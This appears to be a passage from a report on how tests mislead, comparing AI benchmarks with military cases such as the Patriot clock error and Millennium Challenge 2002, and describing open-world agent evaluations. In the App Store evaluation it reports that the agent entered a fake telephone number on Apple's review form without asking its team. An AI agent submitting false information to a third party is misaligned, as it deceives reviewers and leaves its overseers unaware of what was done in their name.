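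One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. We can reproduce GAO's figures by cutting the binary version of one tenth off after 23 places. The smallest unit is then 1/8,388,608 of a second, and one tenth of a second equals 838,860.8 of these units. The computer drops the 0.8, so every tenth of a second comes out too short by

0.8 ÷ 8,388,608 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

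The timing error grows to 0.0034 seconds after one hour (36,000 tenths of a second) and 0.3433 seconds after a hundred hours (3.6 million tenths), which is long enough for a Scud to travel several hundred meters.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
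| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances in GAO's table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last shift about 575 metres, but the outcome is the same at either speed. Israeli crews had found that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours, and the system loses its target when the shift reaches 50%. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, the limit was 8 × 50/20, or about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

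Running time is a fixed variable, so the case bears on premise 2. The Patriot's designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, where it would stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In a two-hour trial, the range gate would have moved by about 14 metres, and repeating the trial many times would have revealed nothing more. In the Gulf, commanders kept the batteries in permanent positions and used them against missiles more than twice as fast as the targets the designers had planned for.

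The Israeli data reached the Army on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Officials considered the Israeli experience unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more. They nevertheless corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify how long that was. They presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose a target. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Switching the battery off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

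Officials did not know how long the crews were running their batteries, and they assumed the convenient answer. Data recorders might have helped. Israeli commanders attached them to their Patriots, but American commanders refused because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

The clock error explains why the battery did not engage the Scud, but a Patriot missile might not have destroyed the Scud even if the battery had fired. One accident also doesn't show that military testing is generally poor. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* offers some broader evidence. It describes the Defense Department's testing approaches as often flawed, and its examples include testing against inaccurate models and failing to test whole systems.

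### An overhead view of missiles

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well at first, on data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. Simpson said its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent" when it was then given data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

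This is an extreme failure of premise 3, because the first dataset had no overhead views of several missiles and the second consisted entirely of them. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the angle. Simpson also gave no accuracy for the first sensor, so nobody can calculate how far accuracy fell.

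The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers on the new data, though it is easy to mistake for that missing figure. If a program reports 90% confidence in each of 100 identifications, its user should expect about ten mistakes, but at 25% accuracy there would be 75. The user could not have avoided them by acting only on confident answers. A program's confidence and its ability to recognise missiles come from training on the same data, so a change of view can make both its answers and its confidence wrong.

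The case rests on a few remarks by one general, and later accounts have made it sound more conclusive than it was. In 2026 Air Force Times wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", though Simpson had described a test with data from a second sensor. The article also cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, on the Pentagon's targeting platform, Maven. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, it was correct less than 30% of the time. Without a human figure for bad weather, it is unclear how much of that drop was due to the software and how much to images that people would also have struggled to read.

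The military often can't check a classifier against new real images, as a clinic can by labelling 200 of its own X-rays. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians from more angles, but few pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are available from new angles. Developers of military systems therefore generate artificial pictures from the real ones, but these show the missing angles only as accurately as the generating program represents them.

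Simpson did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. The test he described also served its purpose, because someone changed the conditions and found the weakness while the program was still experimental.

### Millennium Challenge and the opponent

The Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise concerned premise 4, which covers the opponent. The US Joint Forces Command organised it, from 24 July to 15 August 2002, to assess a way of fighting that it called rapid decisive operations. The exercise cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 people, some with real forces at nine sites and others in simulations at 17. The official reason for holding it was that combat is the wrong place to discover that a theory of war doesn't work (Garamone, 2002, *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*).

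In the Millennium Challenge 2002 war game, which was set in 2007, the American side, Blue, faced a fictional country in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded that country's forces, known as Red. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), explains that he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lights from the control towers because he knew Blue could intercept electronic messages. After Blue issued demands with a deadline and moved more ships into the Gulf, he concluded that his only option was to strike first.

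The strike combined aircraft with missiles, some fired from commercial ships, and overwhelmed Blue's defences. Jones writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* (2024) that it sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, within ten minutes, but OODA Loop describes an attack on a fleet of 16. The exercise's controllers then ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, with no carriers, other major warships or amphibious ships among them. Van Riper says they reached this ruling by working backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue.

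The simulation had a fault that favoured Red by preventing some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. This could be used to defend the ruling, but the fault seems to explain very little of the loss. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare reassessed the damage without the hits by air-launched missiles and judged that one ship would have been saved. The fault was not the only objection to the result, as an adjudicator had also told Van Riper that the attack would not have happened in a real war.

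Red then faced more limits. Only Blue could start a fight at night. The exercise director forbade Van Riper's plan to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland. From 29 July the director sent orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff, and Van Riper no longer controlled his own forces. Some of these orders required Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". Later, when Blue lacked the strength to take four islands at once, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. Because Blue had failed for days to find the enemy commander, the controllers also supplied his location from 5 August until his planned death on 9 August.

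These orders make claims of success in the exercise hard to interpret. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, the commander of Blue's air forces reports that stealth aircraft got inside the enemy's air defences and broke them open for the forces that followed. The orders about radars may not have affected the attacks he was describing, but readers can't tell from his account how the aircraft would have fared against an opponent who kept the radars off.

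Blue's equipment was unrealistic too. Its ships fired 117 missiles at incoming ballistic missiles, but the scenario was set in 2007 and the first 50 missiles capable of this were not due until 2008. Van Riper advises readers to draw no conclusions from the defence's apparent success.

He was not a neutral witness, since he had lost command of his forces and publicly called the exercise rigged. But his report rates the effect of each limit separately, and he considers the one-sided news coverage and the lack of a detailed model of Blue's infrastructure minor. He considers the most serious problem to be that after 29 July Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy who could win. He concludes that the result was "preordained" from 31 July at the latest and that the exercise was useful only as training.

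### The organisers' defence

General William Kernan, head of the Joint Forces Command, gave the organisers' side at a briefing in September 2002. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he accepts that the enemy was free-thinking but "not unconstrained", and argues that any large exercise must constrain the enemy. Time, troops and equipment were limited. The armed forces could spare some ships and aircraft only briefly, because they needed them for operations after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Thousands of soldiers waiting for a landing also can't come back next month, whereas a simulated ship can be restored at once.

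This is a good defence of restoring the fleet. Even Zenko, who called the exercise "corrupted" in the subtitle of *Millennium Challenge* (2015), told Jones that a command responsible for running such a complex exercise would restore the ships if it had to. Testers of AI agents also reset the environment after a failure so that the remaining tasks can run.

The defence does not justify treating the final result as evidence for the concept. Suppose a sound concept of war would win 80% of freely played games and an unsound one 30%. Starting from even odds, a loss in a free game lowers the probability that the concept is sound to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or about 22%. If the organisers would have arranged a final victory whether or not the concept was sound, that victory by itself leaves the probability at 50%. Under these assumptions, only the early loss was informative, although a single game is weak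 evidence about any concept.

It therefore mattered whether the analysis kept the early loss. In War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Gary Anderson, a member of the red team, and Dave Dilegge, who supported the exercise from a separate Pentagon red team, say that it did not. They write that the controllers restored the fleet several times, took away some of Red's abilities each time, and broke a promise to include the earlier rounds in the analysis. The people who had developed the concepts oversaw both teams and the controllers, and their command also ran the analysis. Anderson and Dilegge add that the organisers ignored the results of a rehearsal with Van Riper's team, which should have warned them.

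According to Jones, the official final report mentions the loss but calls it "moderately unsuccessful". In the same report, the U.S. Joint Forces Command describes the exercise as its most extensive and realistic assessment of the concepts so far. Its deputy commander had gone further and claimed that the exercise had validated them, which led Van Riper to criticise it in public.

Kernan, more careful than his deputy, announced that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, a standing headquarters staff and a group to coordinate with civilian agencies. He held back "effects-based operations", the use of every kind of national power to shape an enemy's behaviour, and "operational net assessment", the database and analysis meant to predict that behaviour. Van Riper's report also named the two he held back, and said the exercise had not made the benefits of either evident.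 The organisers and their fiercest critic therefore agreed more than their dispute over rigging suggests. The exercise could still reveal that a tool was missing or a process unfinished, because those findings didn't depend on who won.

### Limits of the comparison

Each of these cases became known because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often military tests mislead. A fair estimate would require a set of tests chosen before anyone knew the outcomes, including tests whose forecasts came true. The Air Force's own history of the bombing in Laos, *The War against Trucks*, warns in its opening pages that methods which succeed brilliantly in tests may fail in combat, but that what fails on one battlefield may succeed years later on another. The evidence on benchmarks is better in this respect, because Recht and colleagues reported how every model did on their new images,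 and the trial of medical assistants had a control group.

Secrecy makes the military record even harder to use. Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, asked the government for Van Riper's report in 2013. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the report's partial release took eleven years and a review by five agencies. Until then, nobody outside the government could compare it with the official account. The secrecy could hide successes as well as failures, so it gives no reason to think the true record is better or worse than the public one.

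Most of the benchmarks in this report are public, so outsiders can check them. METR showed maintainers code that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and OpenAI abandoned the benchmark after its own audit. Igloo White, by contrast, continued for about a year after the Senate criticized it. Researchers can replace a discredited benchmark within months, though the faults in SWE-Bench Pro show that the replacement may be no better. However, models can learn a public benchmark's answers from the web, a danger that secret exercises largely avoid. A company's private tests before a release may get no more outside scrutiny than Millennium Challenge did.

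Edwards offers weak support for the claim that benchmarks mislead, because he mainly asks why American leaders found the vision of automated control so attractive and why it survived evidence of failure. That vision could have survived just as well alongside accurate tests, and a test can be bad without any such vision behind it. The Patriot failed because a computer truncated a fraction and officials guessed wrongly about how crews used the system. Edwards is most useful on Igloo White, where he observes that the operation's figures also served as rhetoric. Anyone who needs such figures to defend a budget has a reason not to check them by looking for wrecked trucks.

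These cases do show that each premise can fail on its own. The Patriot's designers could have had perfect data on every kind of target and still missed the effect of running the system for a hundred hours. A flawless simulation of the Gulf would not have fixed an exercise in which one side took orders from the referee. The examples show testers where to look for faults, but estimating how likely a fault is in a given AI system requires evidence about that system.

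The cases also suggest that thinking of the right question is often not the hardest part. At Thule, nobody had programmed the computer to account for the moon, but in three other cases the relevant information was already available. By 1971 the embassy had estimated how many trucks North Vietnam had, and Van Riper had shown what his forces could do before the controllers took them over. In the Patriot's case, the Army had the Israeli measurement for two weeks and could have replaced "very long run times" with "20 hours" by doing one multiplication.

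## What it means to validate a simulation

Patriot crews would have known the conditions under which their battery worked if they had been told "20 hours" instead of "very long run times." The American military now requires this kind of information about the models and simulations behind its decisions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines three tasks. Verification determines whether a model matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

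Suppose engineers in the 1980s had built a simulation of a Patriot battery to plan the air defence of Western Europe, and had left out the clock error because batteries there would move every few hours. The simulation would pass verification because the program matches its description, which also omits the error. It would also pass validation for use in Europe, because the error is negligible over a few hours, and an official could reasonably accredit it for that use. But in the Gulf, the same program would predict interceptions by a battery that had been running for 100 hours and could no longer find its target. A certificate that covered the program regardless of its use would therefore be wrong in one of the two settings.

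The accuracy a model needs also depends on the decision it informs. A simulation might be good enough to show which of two radars is better but not to forecast how many missiles either would help stop. The Department of Defense therefore requires a statement of intended use to cover the class of problem, how people will apply the model and what kind of output they will use.

The rules also make the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately, so a service that builds a simulation can't approve its own portrayal of the enemy. Each service remains the final authority on how general-use models represent its own forces, which leaves it some room to overstate how well its weapons perform.

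### The argument that nobody can verify a model

The best-known objection to this vocabulary comes from the earth sciences, where officials were using computer models to judge whether a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada would stay safe. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system.

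They start from the meaning of "verify", which is to show that a statement is true. They hold that this is possible only in a closed system, where people have established every component independently and know it to be correct. Proofs in mathematics and logic can be verified in this sense, but everyday statements can't. In their example, a writer promises to stay home and work on a paper the next day if it rains. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was honest, but it left out a circumstance that turned out to matter.

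Natural systems are open in this sense. A groundwater model requires a value at every point for how easily water passes through the rock, but engineers can measure this at only a few boreholes. Measuring it everywhere would require digging out the rock. The model also averages over blocks that may be kilometres wide, which hides any finer structure. Even the measurements rest on assumptions, for example that the minerals in a rock have reached equilibrium with the water around them.

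Different models can also fit the same data. In a simple aquifer, the water levels may depend only on the ratio of the rate at which rain enters to the rock's permeability. If a modeller doubles both, every predicted water level stays the same, but the water moves twice as fast. The original model could then predict that a pollutant will reach a well in 40 years and the modified one in 20, and no measurement of water levels would show which is right.

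A match between prediction and observation can't prove that a model is correct. Suppose someone says she will stay home and revise her paper if it rains. Finding her at home doesn't show that it is raining, because she may also revise at home on a sunny day. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can only confirm a model to a degree. The more numerous and varied its successful predictions, the more probable it is that the model describes the system accurately.

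They apply the same reasoning to a common practice in hydrology. Modellers tune a model to one part of their data and then compare its output with the rest, a step some of them call verification. The model usually fits the second part poorly, so they adjust it again, and the second part becomes tuning data too. AI developers who revise a model after each look at a held-out test set turn the test set into tuning data in the same way.

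The logic is sound, but it applies equally to any general claim about the world, including the claim that a bridge will stand, as Oreskes and colleagues accept. It therefore gives no way to tell a reliable model from an unreliable one. Their evidence from post-audits, which compare old forecasts with what later happened, is more useful for that. In a review of five such studies, no model had predicted the future accurately. Some modellers had misunderstood the system, while others had missed later changes or had tuned their models to records too short to show the full range of natural conditions. Five groundwater studies are a small sample, but they examined forecasts that people had actually made, and they show that a good fit to past data did not ensure accurate forecasts.

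### Adequate for a purpose

Many modellers mean something more modest by "validation". Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, defines a validated model as one that is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements. The modeller must specify the purpose, criteria and context before the test. If the context changes, the model must be validated again, although it remains valid for the original context. In Rykiel's view, the most common fault in ecological modelling is that modellers never state their criteria.

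Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this reply. A model may be adequate for showing that a waste store complies with the regulations, but that offers little assurance if the regulations are lax. They also ask who decides what is acceptable, because modellers who can't meet a criterion may be tempted to relax it. This danger is a reason to fix the criterion in advance and record who chose it, but it doesn't show that the weaker kind of validation is meaningless.

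The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed the reply furthest. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she points out that modellers usually know from the start that their models are false, since they simplify on purpose. Trying to confirm the model itself therefore makes little sense. It can also cause overconfidence, because people who believe a good fit has confirmed the model may trust its other results too. Parker proposes that evaluators instead test whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

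In her main definition, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given context of use if people who use it in that context are very likely to achieve the purpose. The context includes the users, their method and the surrounding circumstances. One of her examples is a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. Its purpose is to predict whether the water at certain places on the coast will exceed a dangerous level within 48 hours. In the context she describes, forecasters at the National Hurricane Center run the model with their usual method, on working computers and in a climate like today's. The model could be adequate in that context but inadequate in a much warmer climate.

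This definition makes the user part of the test. In Parker's terms, the language models in the Oxford medical trial could be adequate for naming conditions from a complete written case but inadequate for helping the public. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes a similar distinction in climate science, where scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but kept them for some other variables.

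An evaluator can test adequacy directly by trying the model in a sample of the uses that matter. Often this is impossible. For example, evaluators can't wait for a nuclear accident to find out whether a model predicts the spread of radioactive material. They have to rely on tests in other places or with other materials, and Parker admits that it can be hard to tell how much evidence success in one context provides about another. She also finds that evaluators seldom explain how they combine their evidence. A Dutch team judged its water-policy model adequate after answering yes to a series of questions about it, but did not explain why those answers were enough.

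Some critics think Parker's standard is so demanding that evaluators will rarely know whether a model meets it. She replies that evaluators can often choose an easier purpose, such as identifying what might happen instead of predicting what will. A buyer can similarly use a benchmark to choose between two AI models without relying on it to predict either one's success rate.

### Sampling behaviour and deriving it

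A simulation derives behaviour from assumptions about how a system works, whereas a benchmark runs the real system and records what it does. When the billing assistant handles 900 of 1,000 emails correctly, that result is an observation and does not depend on any theory of how the assistant works. If those emails are a random sample of the ones that will arrive next week, we can use statistics to forecast next week's performance without such a theory, so the objection that rival models fit the same data does not apply.

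The objection applies again when someone extends the result to other cases, such as the cows on sand that only one of two equally accurate classifiers could recognise. The test's tasks, sandbox and grader also form a model of the work, even though the system being tested is real, and Smith's point about programs and the world applies to that model. A simulated customer is a simulation in the full sense, and the simulated patients in the medical trial behaved quite unlike real ones.

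A storm-surge model contains equations for the movement of water, so forecasters can apply it, with some risk, to a stronger storm than any on record. A benchmark score contains no mechanism, so a score of 90% on emails without photographs gives no figure for emails with them. But a company can test its assistant on a hundred new emails at any time, while forecasters have to wait for a hurricane. People who rely on benchmarks therefore have less excuse for leaving a forecast unchecked. So the conclusion of Oreskes and colleagues applies to benchmark forecasts that go beyond the cases sampled, and hardly at all to the score itself.

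### Combat models on a base of sand

Nobody can start a war to test a combat model either. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) describes the state of American combat modelling at the end of the Cold War. Davis was an analyst at the research organisation RAND, and Blumenthal was a consultant to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Their paper grew out of a 1989 workshop whose participants had all built and used military models. Davis and Blumenthal wanted more and better modelling, but called the Defense Department's approach "fatally flawed".

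The combat models were based on too little evidence and theory about how combat works. The Department of Defense spent heavily on computers, graphics and networks, and little on collecting data. Detailed models needed values for many quantities that no one had measured, and some predicted losses far higher than any in recorded history. Models of ground combat calculated attrition in detail but represented tactics and command with stereotypes, although history suggests that these strongly affect who wins.

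Officers could learn false lessons from such models. Some war games divided the map into hexagons and gave each one the average terrain of its area, which could hide a good road through a mountain range. Davis and Blumenthal report that officers concluded from these games that armies could not cross certain regions, when in fact they could. The officers also concluded that an attack fails without a large advantage in numbers, because the games understated the effects of surprise and fast movement.

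The models also failed when policymakers needed them. In 1989, NATO wanted to know the minimum number of divisions that could hold its front if both sides made deep cuts. Estimates ranged from 15 to 45, and the presenters did not at first mention the disagreement. In November 1990, when the United States was considering a ground attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts had models that dealt almost exclusively with American forces defending.

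Davis and Blumenthal give several reasons why organisations kept using these models. An organisation might accept a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one but faster, fitted the existing databases, made the organisation's weapons look good, or agreed with the impressions of the most senior officer. Analysts complained that deadlines and the upkeep of large models left them no time for research, only for "turning the crank". There had been no major war of the kind the models described for decades, so there were few results to contradict them. One observer told Davis and Blumenthal that, with so much competition for money and attention, exposing one's work to professional criticism was suicide.

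A better reason was that planners had little choice, since budgets and politics limited field exercises and some questions concerned weapons that no army had used. A poor model can be better than none if its users know its faults. Davis and Blumenthal say that small teams of good analysts had long worked around the faults of their own models, and that the danger grew when people unfamiliar with the models used them as black boxes. Someone who reads a leaderboard score usually doesn't know the benchmark's faults either.

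The paper is a diagnosis based on Davis and Blumenthal's own experience, not a survey. They concede that readers may accuse them of leaving out the good news. They also recommend a new government office to promote the kind of research that their own institutions did. Even so, the estimates of 15 and 45 divisions can't both have been right.

A 1975 RAND study, quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), had already made a similar complaint, calling for a major shift of talent from building models to empirical work, including operational testing. The Dupuy Institute considers the modelling community slow to address the problem, although three writers in the journal *Phalanx* published a partial rebuttal in 2018.

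Davis and Blumenthal opposed a central office for accrediting models. A model's suitability depends on the study, so they wanted each study's sponsor to judge whether a model was suitable. They had also seen organisations use concerns about validation to block models outside those organisations' control. The current rules follow part of this advice by tying accreditation to one use and leaving most of the work to the services and agencies. But an official can still complete every form without having good data on how people behave in combat.

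### Computer models inside wargames

In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) raise a related worry about AI. All three work in the US Naval War College's wargaming department, where critics have pressed them to let software decide the outcomes of battles. They argue that this would misuse wargames, which explore how people decide under pressure and with incomplete information and can't forecast who would win.

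Their main argument is that people often accept a model's ruling without question, particularly if it comes with detailed charts. If a human umpire rules that an aircraft carrier has survived a missile attack, the players can ask why and dispute the answer. But the model also relies on assumptions, including how an enemy would behave and how weapons never used in war would perform, and many of these are hard to find in its code. If a result depended on 20 independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 36%. Players may also start trying to beat the program instead of the opponent, and take the wrong lessons into a real war.

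Compton and colleagues accept software where its assumptions are firmer. It can calculate the likely results of common engagements before the game for umpires to look up. It can also work out which sensors would detect which ships, since this depends mostly on physics. AI could also help analysts search the notes after the game.

They offer experience and examples but no measurements, and they are defending their own college's method. Human umpires don't guarantee a valid game either, as the controllers of Millennium Challenge 2002 showed. That exercise supports their point about openness, though, since Van Riper could see each ruling against him and object to it. They also quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who said that the college's simple games before the Second World War had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. This example is less reassuring than they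 suggest, because any method of umpiring could help only with tactics the players had thought of.

### Testing military AI

One remedy for weak simulation models is to test the real equipment, which the American military does in two stages. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specifications, usually under controlled conditions. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use the system effectively under realistic combat conditions. For major weapons programmes, federal law does not count an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation as operational testing. Most AI benchmarks resemble developmental tests, while the medical trial with members of the public was closer to an operational test.

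Simulations can still supplement operational tests, and a separate Department of Defense manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers their validation. It came from the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees this kind of testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to cut its staff to 46 people, about half its previous size, saying some of its functions were redundant. The services conduct most tests themselves, so the cut doesn't prove that weapons are now tested less well, but it leaves fewer people outside the services to check the results. With Igloo White, the most useful doubts came from outside the Air Force.

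Public tests of AI for military work are also scarce. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reports that the number of studies benchmarking language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, and that only about 2% of the total concerned defence. Most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity, which leaves out much of what a military staff does, such as planning and logistics.

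The 2% figure is rough because it comes from a simple search of one public collection of papers. The search would miss classified tests, and it counts papers about benchmarks rather than benchmarks in use. No one knows what the right share would be. Two per cent of 8,208 is about 160 studies, and a unit that plans supply routes may need only one good test of that task. CSIS is also promoting its own set of defence benchmarks.

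Its most useful proposal is to compare how well people do the same military task with and without AI, which would measure how much AI helps the people who will use it. A benchmark for battle plans would still need a grader that can tell a workable plan from an unworkable one, and such a grader is hard to build because evidence about combat is scarce.

The Air Force's DASH-2 exercise in 2025 shows why the grader matters. Human staff and AI tools planned how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports, from Major General Robert Claude's account, that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which made the AI about 400 times as fast per plan. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as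 choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Claude said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

Speed should be measured by the time needed to get a workable plan. The staff took about 5.3 minutes per plan. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check each AI plan, and five of the ten work. The officer then gets five workable plans in about 20 minutes, or one every four minutes, which is only 1.3 times as fast as the staff. If three of the ten work, each workable plan takes almost seven minutes, and the staff are faster. This comparison assumes that all the staff's plans work without a check, which may overestimate the staff's speed.

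Breaking Defense gives no count of unworkable plans for either side, so readers can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth. METR faced the same difficulty when it asked maintainers to judge AI code, so it had them judge human fixes as well. The DASH-2 developers also had only two weeks to build their tools. In DASH-1, earlier that year, the Air Force had claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made. That gain, though smaller, could be more valuable because it came with a statement about errors.

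### An accreditation statement for a benchmark

The Department of Defense requires an accreditation record to include, at minimum, the version of the model, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, the sources and dates of the data, the results with their assumptions and limitations, and the name of whoever made the decision. Most of this also applies to a benchmark. The billing company's statement might look like this.

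| Entry | Billing assistant |
|---|---|
| Version | The model, prompt, software and settings used in the test, with its date |
| Intended use | Deciding whether staff can stop checking the assistant's replies to emails without photographs |
| Criterion, fixed in advance | The whole 95% interval for the error rate lies below 12.5%, the break-even rate |
| Evidence | 1,000 of the company's own emails, each from a different customer; 100 errors, so an interval of 8.1% to 11.9% |
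| Grader | A script checked the amounts; staff read a random sample of replies to judge whether customers could follow them |
| Limits | Emails from spring only, all with account numbers; no database failures and no persistent fraud |
| Decision | Approved until the end of September for emails with an account number and no photograph; staff still approve refunds above £50 |
| Authority | The head of the department that pays for the errors |

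Stating the use narrowly changes the decision. The assistant failed on 40 of the 100 emails with photographs, so if such emails make up a tenth of the mail, its overall error rate is about 13%, just above the break-even rate. A company that looked only at the overall figure would keep checking every reply. If it accredits the assistant separately for each kind of email, it can stop checking nine tenths of the replies and save about £200 per 1,000.

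A benchmark's publisher can't complete this table because it doesn't know how the buyer will use the score. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) finds a similar problem in research on microbes, where adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard for judging data when different people generate and use them. The publisher can still supply the version, the harness, the source of the tasks and the grader's known error rates, but the buyer has to add the use, the criterion and evidence from its own work.

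The dates and the version number in such a statement limit what the approval covers. Complaints about heating charges arrive in winter, so the company needs a new test before then. If the supplier replaces the model in June, the approval lapses in June, even if the new model has a higher benchmark score.

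## Evaluation under open conditions

The billing company can't approve its assistant for winter complaints until it has seen the assistant handle some. Testing under open conditions includes much of what a benchmark leaves out, such as real customers, live services and mistakes with lasting effects. Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to define open-world evaluation, a demanding form of this testing.

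| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sandbox | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One task or a few |
| Human intervention | People only set up the test | People may remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested |
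| Method of judging | One average score | Close reading of the agent's logs, the record of what it did |

An evaluation can be open-world even if it runs in a sandbox, because no single dimension is decisive. In one experiment, Anthropic had a Claude model play the video game Pokémon Red. In another, which cost about $20,000, an Anthropic researcher had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Both ran in sandboxes, but Kapoor and colleagues count them as open-world evaluations because each was a single long task, allowed human help and was judged by what the agents did. The logs can also show where an agent fails. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the Pokémon player was stuck at one point for nearly 80 hours, while most children finish the whole game in about 25.

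Taking place in a real setting does not by itself make work an evaluation under open conditions. Anthropic used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, mainly so that people could fix them. Kapoor and colleagues would count such work as an evaluation only if someone publicly documented what the agents and the people each did. Whether GDPval qualifies depends on whether experts or a language model grade the answers.

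### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues run open-world evaluations in a project called CRUX. For the first, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on the App Store. Many benchmarks test coding, but few test the steps that follow, such as obtaining signing certificates, posting a privacy policy and satisfying Apple's reviewers. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had its own virtual Mac and accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer services. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. The team also did two dry runs that stopped before submission.

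In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or the test's own infrastructure. For example, Apple blocks simulated clicks on certain security dialogs, and OpenClaw crashed once. The other was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details the team had already given it. When the team prompted it, the agent found a stored key and carried on.

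The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The team had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed the checks to subagents and kept shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

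The logs also showed that the agent had entered a fake telephone number, one reserved for fictional use, on Apple's review form. It had asked for help with the login details but didn't ask the team for a real number. Apple approved the app despite the fake number, a sound switch that does nothing, and a screenshot with obvious formatting errors.

A benchmark that checked only whether Apple accepted the app would have recorded a success and missed all of this. A benchmark that allowed no human help might have recorded a failure at the first security dialog. In a simulated App Store, approval would probably be immediate, so the test would leave out the wait that accounted for nearly all the cost.

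The app was simple by design, and Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the evaluation also doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection. Someone who concludes from this open-world evaluation that agents can publish apps in general is still making a closed-world assumption.

### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on harder work by giving each one the main question of an unpublished AI paper and asking the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

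Ordinary peer review is a less reliable test. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and web access.

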